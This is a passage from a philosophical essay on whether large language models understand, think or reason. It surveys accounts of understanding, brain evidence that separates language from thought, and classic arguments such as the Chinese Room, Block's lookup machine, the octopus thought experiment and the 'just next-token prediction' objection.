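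If accuracy did not matter, though, a coherent delusion would count as understanding. Jonathan Kvanvig therefore requires a person's central beliefs about a subject to be true but allows mistakes about peripheral ones. This fits how we credit experts with understanding even though they all have some details wrong, but he still needs to explain which beliefs are central. His requirement also implies that Elgin's second grader understands nothing about human evolution.

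Idealisations may threaten accuracy less than they seem to. Duncan Pritchard points out that a scientist can use the ideal gas law without believing that any gas obeys it exactly, and that a scientist who took it literally would understand gases less well. Michael Strevens adds that a good idealisation shows which factors make no difference. Someone who understands falling knows that they can ignore the air when working out how long a stone takes to fall from a table, but not when working out the same for a feather.

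By a standard like Kvanvig's, an LLM that gets the date of a battle wrong may still understand the war. An error about who was fighting whom would count much more heavily against its understanding.

### Does system S understand target T?

Chen and colleagues phrase questions about machine understanding as "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is what it is supposed to understand. Anyone asking the question needs to specify both, since S might be a single trained model or the same model with access to the internet, and T might be English syntax or the patient who is typing. Chen and colleagues describe two core accounts of understanding and two requirements that someone could add to either, but they do not defend one definition.

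On a model-based account, understanding something means having the right internal states, such as representations or algorithms that capture its structure. Deeper understanding then means a deeper internal model. Newton's laws are deeper than Kepler's, for example, because one can derive Kepler's from Newton's. One difficulty is that someone could have the right representation but fail to use it properly. If scans showed that a man's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation, but he regularly misapplied it, we would hesitate to say he understood it. One can reply that the representation must also guide behaviour. Yildirim and Paul include this condition in their definition of a world model, an internal representation that preserves the structure of part of the real world, though definitions vary. But this condition makes understanding depend partly on a person's abilities, when the account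 was supposed to explain it by what is inside them.

On an ability-based account, understanding consists in what a system can do, whatever goes on inside it. Woodward's questions, Hills's list and Wittgenstein's view of words all fit this account. But it can be difficult to work out which ability a set of successes reveals. A system that accurately predicts how objects fall in a vacuum might understand falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects in a vacuum.

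Some people would add that the system must have acquired its model or abilities in the right way. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has got to know a patient called Alex over many conversations. Another woman, Alex B., is so similar that conversations with her would have left the therapist in the same internal state, but it has never talked to her. If you feel that the therapist understands Alex but not Alex B., you think causal history matters, since nothing else differs.

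A case from Kvanvig supports the opposite view. Someone reads a history of the Comanche that is full of errors, but by a fluke his dyslexia turns every error into a truth. Kvanvig says the reader could come to understand the history because he has the connections right. Grimm and Pritchard find it implausible that anyone could come to understand the world through that sort of luck. For LLMs, this question is usually whether text written by people who have eaten strawberries connects a model to strawberries closely enough for the model to understand them.

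### Whether understanding requires conscious experience

Understanding may also require the relevant conscious experience. Suppose you know that the sun is 1.3 million times the size of the earth, and someone shows you a bowling ball beside a peppercorn. You then seem to understand the fact better, or perhaps in a new way, and some philosophers think this understanding requires the experience of imagining. The case is stronger with emotions. Stephen Turner says that a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is "is not making a comment about semantics". She means that her daughter has not experienced love, even though she can use the word.

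This requirement differs from the claim that understanding is a feeling. People often feel they understand something when they don't. According to the psychologist Frank Keil, many of us think we understand how a helicopter takes off or how pedals drive a bicycle, but are badly mistaken. Conspiracy theories can also give believers a strong feeling that everything makes sense. The philosopher Henk de Regt concludes that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

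Even for love, experience might matter only as a means to understanding. Chen and colleagues suggest that living through love could be the only way to build an adequate internal model of it, in which case the understanding would be the model itself. Critics of the tradition that tries to understand people from the inside have noted that someone can live through events and be unable to explain them. So experience does not guarantee understanding, though it may still be necessary for some of it.

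The requirement is much harder to justify for understanding pipes or prime numbers than for understanding grief. Anyone who applies it to an LLM also has to find out whether the LLM has experiences, and there is no widely accepted way to do so.

### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

Chen and colleagues use two imaginary programs to show how the accounts differ. Each receives a number of seconds and returns the distance an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP finds the answer in a stored table of observations for one second, two seconds and so on. It gets 83 per cent of test inputs right. EQUATION calculates the distance with the formula d = 0.5gt², where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. The formula ignores air resistance, which affected the observed distances, and EQUATION gets only 76 per cent right.

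Two scientists agree on all this but disagree about which program has the deeper understanding of falling objects. Dr Benchmark chooses LOOK-UP because she thinks that doing well on the test is at least part of what understanding is. Dr Decode thinks the score is only indirect evidence of understanding, and he chooses EQUATION because of how it works inside.

Now suppose someone enters 2.5 seconds, which is not in the table. EQUATION computes 0.5 × 9.8 × 2.5² and returns about 30.6 metres. LOOK-UP has nothing to return. A programmer could patch it to average the neighbouring entries, but the average of the distances for two and three seconds is about 31.9 metres. Even without air resistance, that is more than a metre too far, because the distance grows with the square of the time.

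On a model-based account, EQUATION has the better claim to understanding even before anyone enters 2.5, because it represents how distance depends on time and the table does not. On an ability-based account, the answer depends on which ability matters. LOOK-UP has the better claim if it is scoring well on the original test, and EQUATION does if it is handling times that nobody supplied in advance.

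Adding a requirement about causal history complicates the comparison. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, the table is directly connected to particular objects falling through air. That might justify saying it understands something narrow about those objects in those conditions, but hardly that it understands gravity. The example does not specify where EQUATION came from. Requiring conscious experience doesn't help much, because we have no reason to think either program has experiences. Chen and colleagues suggest that experience may still influence our intuitions about similar cases, such as John Searle's Chinese Room, where a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook.

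It would be odd to say that EQUATION understands falling in any rich sense, because it is one line of arithmetic that accepts only a time. To find how far the object would have fallen on the moon, you have to change g to about 1.6 yourself, which gives 5 metres. In Woodward's terms, the program can answer one kind of question about how things might have been different. The comparison shows that a higher score can go with less understanding, on any account of understanding based on more than the score.

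### What constitutes understanding and what is evidence of it

The two scientists cannot settle their argument by running the test again, because they disagree about how the score relates to understanding. Dr Decode treats the answer of 30.6 metres as evidence that the program contains something like the formula. He could be wrong, since a table with an entry for every tenth of a second would give the same answer. If he opened the program and found such a table, he would withdraw his claim that the program understood.

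Someone with an ability-based account would not have to withdraw the claim that the program understands merely because of what was inside it. But for her too, a single right answer is usually only evidence of understanding, because the ability covers indefinitely many time values and no test can include them all. She would have to change her mind if the program failed at 2.55 seconds.

The same confusion arises with examinations. We treat a law student's bar exam score as a sign of general ability because of what we know about people who pass. OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent, and Chen and colleagues question whether the score indicates the same general ability in a model. Examining a network's internals does not avoid the problem, because researchers often infer what the network represents from correlations or from its behaviour. Evidence for a model-based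 claim is therefore usually indirect too.

### Pieces of a map in a bag

*Insofar As I Think LLMs “Don’t Really Understand Things”*, a forum post from November 2025, describes what a sceptic thinks LLMs lack. He asks the reader to imagine photographing small pieces of a world map, putting the photographs in a bag and losing the map. In his analogy, a person would try to piece the map back together, while an LLM would leave the photographs in the bag. It could join three or four to answer a question, but it would never notice that the pieces do not all fit together, or look at the whole map and think of continental drift.

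His main example is mathematical proofs, in which he has often seen LLMs define a symbol and later use it as if it meant something incompatible. When he writes a proof, he ideally starts with an intuitive picture of why the claim is true and translates it into a proof, so the parts agree because they come from the same picture. He takes the inconsistent symbols as strong evidence that the LLM had no such picture. In Chen and colleagues' terms, he has a model-based account of understanding and uses performance as evidence. He admits that larger models assemble larger consistent pieces, but tentatively replies that people can notice and repair inconsistencies as they go, without needing a bigger brain.

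Several readers answered that people do not make their beliefs cohere either. One had played a video game for dozens of hours before realising that two of his rules of thumb contradicted each other. Another said that undergraduates and professional mathematicians often make this kind of mistake in proofs. A third pointed out that millions of people must have looked at a world map without thinking of continental drift. The comparison itself also drew the objection that someone you debated a hundred times would look shallow too if his memory were wiped after each debate.

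These replies show that understanding cannot require complete coherence, or nobody would understand anything. People and LLMs may still differ in how coherent they are, and in how readily they repair a contradiction once they have met it. The post relies on its writer's impressions of the models he had used by late 2025, which are thin evidence about either difference. To get better evidence, one reader proposed shuffling together the sentences of two proofs that use the same variable names and asking a model to reconstruct both.

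## What thinking is, and how the three terms overlap

"Thinking" has a wide sense and a narrow one. In the wide sense, people think whenever they have ideas in mind or do something with them, so remembering a holiday and imagining a beach both count. In the narrow sense, thinking is directed and deliberate, as when a passenger works out whether she will make her connection if the train arrives ten minutes late. If she looks out of the window and lets her mind wander instead, she is thinking only in the wide sense. Philosophers in the tradition of Descartes, who called the mind a thinking thing, go further and count every mental event as thought, even seeing the rain.

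Each layer of an LLM turns some internal representations into others, but this counts as thinking in the wide sense only if those representations are mental. If only a mind can have mental representations, we would have to know whether an LLM has a mind before we could apply the definition. Dropping the word "mental" would make the definition cover LLMs, but it would also cover pocket calculators.

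In the narrow sense, thinking also requires trying to settle something and being able to change course when a line of thought fails. A reasoning model's chain of thought often reads as if the model is doing both, but the text may not accurately reflect the model's computation.

### Whether thinking must be conscious

If you ask a friend what she is thinking, you expect her to be able to tell you, so the everyday word usually suggests conscious thought. But people also give up on a problem and find the answer in the shower the next morning, which is easy to explain if they kept working on it unconsciously. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe a similar case, in which an absorbed reader finds himself believing that his roommate is home. Anyone who doesn't call this thinking needs another word for a process that reaches answers and beliefs as conscious thought does.

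Deliberate thought without consciousness is harder to imagine, at least in a person. Anyone who includes consciousness in the definition of thinking will have to leave open whether LLMs think, and the same is true of whether they understand if understanding requires experience.

### Language and thought in the brain

Research on the brain suggests that adults can do a great deal of thinking without language, although many people notice a voice in their heads when they think, and Plato described thinking as the soul's silent conversation with itself. If thinking were silent speech, an LLM's fluency would be good evidence that it thinks.

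*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) reviews evidence from brain scans and from people who have lost the ability to use language. The scans show a network of areas, usually in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that responds when people hear, read or produce sentences. It doesn't respond when they do arithmetic, reason logically, make sense of a computer program or work out what someone else believes. Logic and mathematics engage a different set of areas, called the multiple demand network, even when the problem is in words.

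Aphasia is a loss of language that usually follows a stroke. People with global aphasia, the most severe form, can neither produce nor understand more than a handful of words. Some can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems, reason about cause and effect and handle complicated social situations. Conversely, people with semantic dementia can go on speaking but lose their knowledge of the world, such as the usual color of pumpkins, and they struggle even when the experimenter tests them with pictures instead of words.

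Some animals also have concepts without words for them. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) mentions pigeons that learned to pick out photographs with a person in them and could then do so with new ones.

The evidence from aphasia is mixed. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* reports on patients who had to sort cards into categories by rules they worked out for themselves. Seventy per cent managed at least two of the six categories, but none of those patients had a severe language impairment. Every patient with Wernicke's aphasia, which severely impairs comprehension, managed one category or none. Many patients whose main problem was grammar did well, and the researchers conclude that reasoning is independent of grammar. They also looked for patients who had largely lost comprehension but still reasoned normally, and found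 none.

This does not show that reasoning requires language, because one stroke can damage two neighbouring systems. A person who has lost language but still reasons well is more informative. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* describes two people with global aphasia, one of whom could write the names of only 2 out of 60 items. It concludes that people can make sense of events without an intact language network. Yet both patients did well at matching words to pictures, so the study is better evidence about grammar and speech than about the meanings of words.

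Even if adults can think without language, they may have needed it to learn to think. Mahowald and colleagues note that children who get access to language late are late in learning to reason about other people. Among adults, knowing particular number words predicts the ability to represent exact numbers.

### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald and colleagues use the brain evidence to distinguish two kinds of linguistic competence. Formal competence means getting a language's form right, such as knowing that "blick" could be an English word but "bnick" could not, or that "the keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet" takes "are" rather than "is". Functional competence means using language to do things in the world, which takes reasoning, knowledge of facts, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. In humans, formal competence depends on the language network, while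 functional competence relies largely on other brain systems.

They warn against assuming that anything good at language must also be good at thinking. The assumption works fairly well for people, whose sentences usually draw on what they know and want, but we can't apply it to LLMs without checking. It is also a mistake to assume that a model bad at thinking must be a poor model of language. One of their examples shows that a model can be better at language than at thinking. Language models could handle the form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but when told that the syntax was better, they had trouble concluding that the semantics was better too.

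They concluded that LLMs had nearly human formal competence in English and patchy functional competence. They based this on models up to GPT-4 and cite, for example, GPT-3's failures at adding three-digit numbers. An LLM that can disprove a conjecture of Erdős is far more capable than that, so the distinction holds up better today than the conclusion. They did not rule out functional competence in models trained on text, but speculated that such models would need, or at least benefit from, separate mechanisms for the two kinds of competence, as in the brain.

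Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for such a separation in five LLMs. For each of ten tasks, they found a small part of the network that could do the task by itself. The parts for formal tasks overlapped little with the parts for functional tasks, but they also overlapped little with one another, so the models had nothing like a single language network. The formal parts did perform one another's tasks better than they performed functional tasks. Hanna and colleagues add that some critics of the brain research object to its reliance on scans, and others to separating formal from functional language at all. Even a clear result would be weak evidence about whether LLMs think, because a system could think without sharing the brain's layout.

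The brain research also bears on understanding. "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine until you try to say what it means. Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) use this sentence in *What does it mean to understand language?* to distinguish shallow from deep understanding. They argue that the brain's language system provides only shallow understanding, based on how people use words. It responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sentence about walking a dog in the park. For deep understanding, the brain has to pass the information to other systems, which build models of the minds, objects and places a sentence describes.

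If this is right, then understanding a sentence deeply involves thinking about its subject, at least in people. Casto and colleagues offer this idea as a hypothesis to test, and they acknowledge that some earlier findings that seemed to support similar ideas have failed to replicate. They compare the language system to early LLMs such as GPT-2, and say researchers still disagree about how much meaning a system can get from the statistics of language alone.

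An LLM's processing may not be merely verbal, even though its output consists of words. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether the computation behind a chain of thought is linguistic. Some models can carry out intermediate steps without writing any words.

### Learning by thinking

If three interlocking gears sit in a row and the left one turns clockwise, which way does the right one turn? Most people picture the gears turning and "see" that the right one also turns clockwise, although nobody has shown them this. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo calls this learning by thinking, which means gaining new knowledge or abilities without new information from outside. Her paper *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (2024) discusses how this is possible, given that the thinker has only what was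 already in her mind.

Lombrozo answers that a mind can contain information in a form it cannot yet use. A driver may know that today is Wednesday and that she must not park in a certain lot on Wednesdays, yet still drive there. Once she puts the two facts together, she can turn the other way, allow time for a longer walk and warn a colleague. Lombrozo compares putting the facts together with rewriting a Roman numeral in Arabic numerals. The number stays the same, but it is easier to see whether it is even, and we can use different methods of calculation.

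Some conclusions take more steps to reach. Suppose that everyone loves anyone who loves someone, and that your neighbour Sarah loves Taylor Swift. It follows that Donald Trump loves Kamala Harris, though few people see this at once. Sarah loves someone, so everyone loves Sarah, including Harris. Harris therefore loves someone too, so everyone loves Harris, including Trump. As Lombrozo points out, our beliefs have endless consequences, so a mind with limited time has to work them out when it needs them.

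She also gives an example in which a user asked GPT-4 whether 420 is 60 per cent of 700. The model answered no, then calculated that 0.60 × 700 = 420 and withdrew its first answer without anyone having corrected it.

Something like this counts as learning by thinking only if it meets three conditions. The answer must not have come from outside, such as from a web search or a user's hint. The model must also have been unable to answer reliably without the intermediate text. If GPT-4 would have answered yes nine times out of ten without it, the calculation only corrected an occasional mistake. Finally, the text must contribute to the answer, which researchers can check by altering the text and seeing whether the answer changes.

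Lombrozo describes one reason intermediate steps could make a real difference. Suppose the training text often mentions a village with its river, and the river with the sea it flows into, but never the village with the sea. A model that has to name the sea straight away can only guess. If it writes down the river first, it can use two connections it has learned.

People often remember what they worked out the day before. An LLM's weights don't normally change while it answers, so what it worked out is lost after the conversation unless someone saves the text or trains the model on it. If learning has to last, GPT-4 did not learn what it found out. Lombrozo allows that LLMs may only mimic human reasoning, but she claims that intermediate steps play a similar role in LLMs and people, even if the mechanisms differ.

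### Four cases that separate the terms

A man on a bus pictures his old school, then a teacher, then the teacher's dog. He is thinking in the wide sense, but each image only reminds him of the next, and he concludes nothing.

A student solves 3x + 5 = 20 with a memorised rule, which is to move a number across the equals sign and change its sign. She writes 3x = 15 and then x = 5. She could solve similar equations with other numbers, unlike a student who can only recite a proof. But she doesn't know that the rule works because subtracting 5 from both sides keeps them equal.

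A chess master glances at a board and sees, without going through any moves, that White's king is in danger. Psychologists who distinguish fast, automatic processing from slow, deliberate processing would class this as fast. Yet she can say at once that the king would be safe if the pawn in front of it had not moved.

The last case is the absorbed reader's unconscious inference that his roommate is home.

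| | Thinking, wide sense | Thinking, narrow sense | Reasoning | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daydream | Yes | No | No | Not required |
| Algebra by rote | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a general procedure is enough | Little |
| Chess master's glance | Yes, unless it is only perception | No | Not deliberate reasoning | Yes |
| Unconscious inference | Yes, if thinking can be unconscious | No | Yes for Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum; outside Boghossian's account | Not required |

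Understanding is a state or an ability, whereas thinking and reasoning are activities. A chess master who is asleep still understands chess, so understanding something doesn't require thinking or reasoning about it at that moment. Whether it requires being able to do so depends on the account of understanding. Hills's ability-based account does require it, because the abilities she lists include drawing the right conclusions in similar cases. A model-based account requires it only if we add that the system must be able to reason with its model.

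For Boghossian, who is concerned with conscious, voluntary reasoning, reasoning entails thinking in the narrow sense. For Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, and for Buckner, it entails thinking only in the wide sense. If following a general procedure were enough for reasoning, reasoning would not entail thinking at all, since a calculator follows one without thinking. Deliberate thinking does not entail reasoning on any of these accounts, because you can try hard to remember a name, or picture a sofa in your living room, without drawing a conclusion.

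On all of these accounts, people can reason about a subject they don't understand, as the example of Malament-Hogarth space-times shows. But Boghossian's taking condition requires the reasoner to have some grasp of how the premises support the conclusion, so for him reasoning entails understanding the step. The student with the equation may lack this understanding if she trusts the rule only because her teacher gave it to her. An LLM could likewise have a procedure that works for any equation but be unable to explain why it works.

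### Turing, submarines and the use of words

Because "think" has so many senses, "Can machines think?" may seem to be only a question about words. Alan Turing took a similar view in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), and *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) quotes his reasons. Turing thought it "dangerous" to define "machine" and "think" by how people normally use them, because the answer would then depend on a statistical survey, which he called "absurd". He considered the question itself "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He proposed asking instead whether a computer could do well in an imitation game, in which an interrogator questions hidden players and tries to tell the machine from the human.

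Turing also predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them. The word "computer" had already come to include machines. Rapaport points out that Turing used it in 1936 only for people who calculate, but by 1950 was distinguishing human computers from digital ones.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1984 that whether machines can think is about as relevant as whether submarines can swim. We know how submarines move, and calling it swimming would change nothing about them. The comparison suits the part of the dispute about LLMs that concerns words, but not the part that concerns what the models do, because nobody understands LLMs as well as engineers understand submarines. If an LLM only retrieves text that resembles old solutions, we should expect it to fail on new kinds of problem, whether or not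 we call what it does thinking.

Rapaport defends Turing by arguing that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people take an LLM to be intelligent. He compares the interrogator to a judge in a cooking competition, who has no independent standard of good cooking. Credulous judges, including much of the public, already accept LLMs as intelligent, but incredulous judges, who look for weaknesses, generally do not. Rapaport advises us to be more like the incredulous judges. Google's AI overview once told him that the actor David Alan Grier was also a professor of science and technology policy, because it had merged two men with the same name.

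Rapaport says that how a system passes the test is irrelevant, since the judge sees only its output. But he then lists eighteen things that intelligence may require, and some of them are hard to judge from output alone. For example, he grants that LLMs seem to make inferences, but discounts this because they do not use "a reasoning module". This objection is about how the model works, which he had said was irrelevant.

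### Stipulated criteria

Another way to deal with an argument over words is to stipulate what they mean. Bhatt (2025), in *Bhatt Conjectures*, proposes these definitions:

- A system reasons about a class of problems if and only if it finds the correct solution from any logically equivalent statement of the premises, and continues to succeed when the form of the problem is unlike anything in its training.
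- A system understands a subject if and only if, for every proposition φ about it, the system can turn any accurate representation of φ into an internal state from which it can recover whether φ is true. This must also work for representations that are independent of the training data, and the internal state must let the system answer new questions, such as what follows from φ.

If φ is "water freezes at 0 °C", the system has to recognise it as true both in a sentence and as a line on a phase diagram. Bhatt says that understanding a factual subject in this sense entails being able to reason about it, but not the other way round. He also defines "deep understanding", which adds subjective experience, a grasp of causes and an awareness of one's own reliability. He accepts that nobody can test for subjective experience.

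People would often fail these tests. One test restates the problem in another natural language, so under a strict reading of the definition, someone who speaks only English does not reason. Bhatt also calls his conditions necessary and sufficient by construction, but concludes that they are not sufficient. If "reasoning" just means meeting the conditions, then meeting them must be sufficient. Bhatt must therefore have another idea of reasoning in mind when he says they are not, and people can disagree about that idea too.

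Stipulating a definition settles what a claim means, but not whether the claim is true or whether the defined property is the one that other people care about. Two researchers who adopt Bhatt's definition can stop arguing about the word and test whether a model still solves some Sudoku puzzles after they are restated in logical notation. Suppose a company stipulates that a model "reasons" if it scores 90 per cent on a particular logic test, and its model does. A hospital that buys the model because it "reasons" will expect it to cope with patients unlike any case in the test, but the company's definition gives the hospital no grounds for expecting that.

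## Arguments that claim to settle the question without testing models

Some arguments about LLMs rely on facts that we know without testing a model. An LLM is a computer program, it learned from text, and it produces one token at a time. Sceptics have argued from each of these facts that an LLM cannot understand or reason, however well it performs. Two philosophers have argued the opposite from another familiar fact, that chatbots answer our questions.

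### The Chinese Room

In the late 1970s, researchers at Yale had a program that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp and he storms out without paying. The program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so. Supporters said such a program literally understood the story. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) replied by imagining himself doing the program's work.

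John Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read. He follows rules in English that identify the symbols only by shape and specify which ones to hand out in response to which others. The people outside call some of the papers they give him a story and others questions, and they call what he hands back answers. With good enough rules, his answers would be as good as a native speaker's, but he would not understand a word of them.

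The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. If running the right program is enough for understanding, then some program for Chinese would make anything that ran it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run any such program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

Searle accepts that machines can think, because brains are machines. He denies only that running a program is enough for understanding, and he attributes human understanding to the causal powers of the brain. To conclude that LLMs don't understand, we also need the premise that the computers running them have no other property that could produce understanding, which the story about the room doesn't establish.

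Critics who give the systems reply agree that the man understands no Chinese, but they say he is only one component. The whole system, including the rulebook and the scrap paper, runs the program and may understand Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do the calculations in his head and go outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know which squiggle means "hamburger".

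David Cole and Ned Block reply that a man who had memorised the rules would be more like two people in one head. Cole suggests asking the room how tall it is or what it had for breakfast. The answers would not be Searle's, and his memories and opinions would play no part in producing them. If anyone understands the Chinese, it isn't Searle, so his failure to understand is little evidence that no one does. Searle says that this begs the question, because the only reason to believe in a second understander is that the answers are good. He is right that good answers don't prove understanding, but his argument was meant to show that there is no understanding, and what he can report about himself doesn't show that.

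People who make another objection, the robot reply, agree that a computer shut in a room couldn't know what "hamburger" means. They propose putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, so that it can learn about hamburgers as a child does. Searle answers that some of the symbols he receives could come from the camera, and some of those he hands out could move the arms, without his knowing it. He also observes that they give up the claim he was attacking, because they require causal contact with the world as well as a program.

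If Searle's Chinese room ran an LLM, the rulebook would contain only the weights and instructions for multiplying and adding them, with no rules about Chinese. Searle considered a similar case, a program that simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. He replied that a man could run it by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, and that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

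But our intuitions are harder to trust at the scale of a language model. A model with a billion weights, which is small by current standards, needs about two billion arithmetic steps for each token. At one step a second, the man would take more than 60 years to produce a single token. Cole imagines that each of his neurons is conscious and understands no English. The neurons would wrongly doubt that together they produce someone who does.

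### A machine that looks everything up

Block is also responsible for a thought experiment from 1981 about the Turing test:

1. A machine could converse intelligently by searching a database of all possible exchanges for the user's words and printing the stored reply.
2. Such a machine would not be intelligent.
3. So intelligent conversation does not guarantee intelligence.

A sceptic who wants to use this against LLMs must also claim that an LLM is such a machine. Millière and Buckner answer that it literally isn't, and arithmetic shows why it couldn't be. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even if only one in 10³⁰⁰ made sense, 10¹⁷⁰ would remain. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights can hold only 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, too few to store one bit for each sensible text, let alone a reply.

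Studies from 2025 that Millière and Buckner cite also support this. LLMs memorise some of their training text word for word, but they also produce text that appears nowhere in it, and Morris and colleagues found that there is a limit to how much they can memorise. Højer says we could in principle write out an enormous table for any LLM. That table would describe what the model does, but the model does not contain it.

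An LLM must therefore have some way of producing answers that covers many texts at once, but it could be a crude one. Millière and Buckner describe a more sophisticated sceptic who thinks that LLMs mostly interpolate, handling cases similar enough to their training examples and failing on the rest. Counting possible texts does not refute that sceptic. It also does not affect Block's own conclusion, which challenges the view that conversation alone could prove a machine intelligent.

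### The octopus and the parrot

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller asked readers to imagine two English speakers who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and it gradually learns to predict how one speaker will reply to the other. It has never seen the things they discuss, and if someone put a coconut and a rope in front of it, it couldn't tell which was the coconut. Bender and Koller conclude that it has learned the form of English without the meaning. Their argument about LLMs goes roughly like this:

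1. To understand language is to grasp how its forms connect to something outside language.
2. Nobody can learn those connections from form alone.
3. LLMs learn only from form.
4. So LLMs do not understand language.

In a 2021 paper, Bender and three co-authors gave this view its slogan when they called a language model a "stochastic parrot", a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they combine, without reference to meaning.

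Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would fail if it impersonated one of the speakers and the other, facing an angry bear, asked how to make a weapon out of sticks. They thought that completing "Three plus five equals" was beyond any model trained purely on text. LLMs have since learned to do such sums, so that prediction was wrong. But someone who defines meaning as a connection to the world can say that a system might get every sum right and still not know what "three" means.

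In *Going Whole Hog*, a book defending the view that LLMs have minds, Cappelen and Dever (2025) reject the claim that text lacks the necessary connections to the world. They appeal to externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on its causal and social history, not only on what is in the speaker's head. We can talk about Plato without having met him, and about the Tianzi mountains without having been there. In Saul Kripke's well-known example, someone can be completely wrong about who Kurt Gödel was and still refer to him by name. An LLM's training text comes from people who had contact with the things they wrote about, or who got their words from others who had, so Cappelen and Dever think the text puts the model in causal contact with those things.

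They also call it an "insane standard" to require that speakers be able to pick out what their words refer to, since few of us could recognize Plato by sight but we can still refer to him.

Causal history isn't enough for reference, however. A photocopier's copies of the word "Plato" also have a history that leads back to Plato, and nobody thinks the photocopier is talking about him. Externalists often say that a speaker must intend to use a name as others do, in which case whether an LLM refers to Plato depends on whether it has anything like intentions. Reference also takes very little understanding. A child who has overheard the name "Gödel" can refer to him by asking who Gödel was.

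Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière challenge the premise that LLMs learn only from form. They distinguish referential grounding, which connects a representation to the thing it is about, from connections between representations. They argue that training after pretraining can give a model's internal states the function of representing the world. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped ancestors with hearts to survive. Similarly, human raters may prefer the answer "Paris" because Paris is the capital of France. If one of the model's internal states helps it get such facts right, training preserves that state because of how it relates to the world.

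However, raters can only reward what seems true to them. The philosopher Emma Borg, whom Cappelen and Dever quote, argues that LLM outputs aim at plausibility, not truth, and training on human rankings could easily encourage that. This worry is weaker for reasoning models trained on maths problems, because a program checks their answers. In either case, Mollo and Millière's account requires the model to have internal states of the right kind, and only experiments can show whether it does.

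### Evidence only about words

The philosophers Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argue in *Why ChatGPT Doesn't Think* that ChatGPT does not think, and they base the argument on rationality. One way to reconstruct the reasoning is:

1. Anything that thinks responds rationally to its evidence.
2. ChatGPT's evidence concerns only how words occur together.
3. Such evidence supports conclusions about words, but not about anything else.
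4. If ChatGPT thinks, its thoughts are about things such as whisky, as its sentences seem to be.
5. So ChatGPT does not think.

Someone who doubts the fourth premise could draw the weaker conclusion that ChatGPT can at best think about words. When it writes "whisky is made from grain", it might be thinking, but only about which words go with "whisky".

Shannon Vallor, another philosopher, has a similar view of what LLMs can learn from text. She says an LLM's model contains only the patterns linking sentences, so the LLM has no access to any relationship involving whisky that sentences about whisky don't reflect.

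The third premise seems too strong. An astronomer's evidence may consist of marks on a detector, but it supports conclusions about stars because stars cause the marks. Historians think about Plato using evidence from manuscripts. The distribution of words in English also has causes outside language. For example, "whisky" often occurs near "grain" partly because people make whisky from grain.

A defender can reply that the astronomer already knew about a world of objects before she saw the detector, whereas an LLM starts with nothing but text. This difference is real, but it is not obvious why it would prevent an LLM from representing the causes of the text. Vallor may be right that an LLM misses whatever people have never written down about whisky. Its knowledge of whisky would then be incomplete, like that of a person who has never smelled it, but it would not follow that the knowledge was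 about the word "whisky" rather than the drink.

### "It only predicts the next token"

The most common argument of all is that LLMs merely predict tokens. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has called them "little more than autocomplete on steroids". Set out in full, the argument needs these premises:

1. Developers train LLMs to predict the next token.
2. A system does only what its developers trained it to do.
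3. Predicting the next token is not reasoning.
4. So LLMs do not reason.

Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. They think the argument overlooks later training, which aims at things other than predicting text, and treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. For example, a pupil whose teacher rewards only high marks in arithmetic may learn to add. The forum post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* points out that the argument would apply to us too, since evolution, which is also an optimisation process, shaped human cognition.

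The premise that prediction isn't reasoning is also weak, because "predicting the next token" describes a task without specifying how a system does it. To reliably predict what comes after "48 + 77 =" and similar sums, including sums of numbers that never appeared together in its training data, a system has to add the numbers or do something equivalent.

Cappelen and Dever object more generally to arguments of the form "it's just an X". A hundred-dollar bill is just dyed linen and cotton, for example, but it is also valuable. They consider a sceptic who adds that token prediction fully explains everything an LLM does. They reply that if "everything" includes understanding what a question means, the sceptic has admitted that LLMs understand, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed from the start that they don't.

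This reply is too quick. Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse Clever Hans was responding to people's faces. That explained every correct tap of the hoof without first assuming that the horse couldn't do arithmetic, and it left no need to suppose that he could. A sceptic about LLMs could in principle do the same, but Pfungst had to run experiments to find out what the horse was responding to. "It predicts tokens" describes what a model does without explaining why its answers are correct, just as "it taps its hoof" would for the horse.

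### An appearance of abduction

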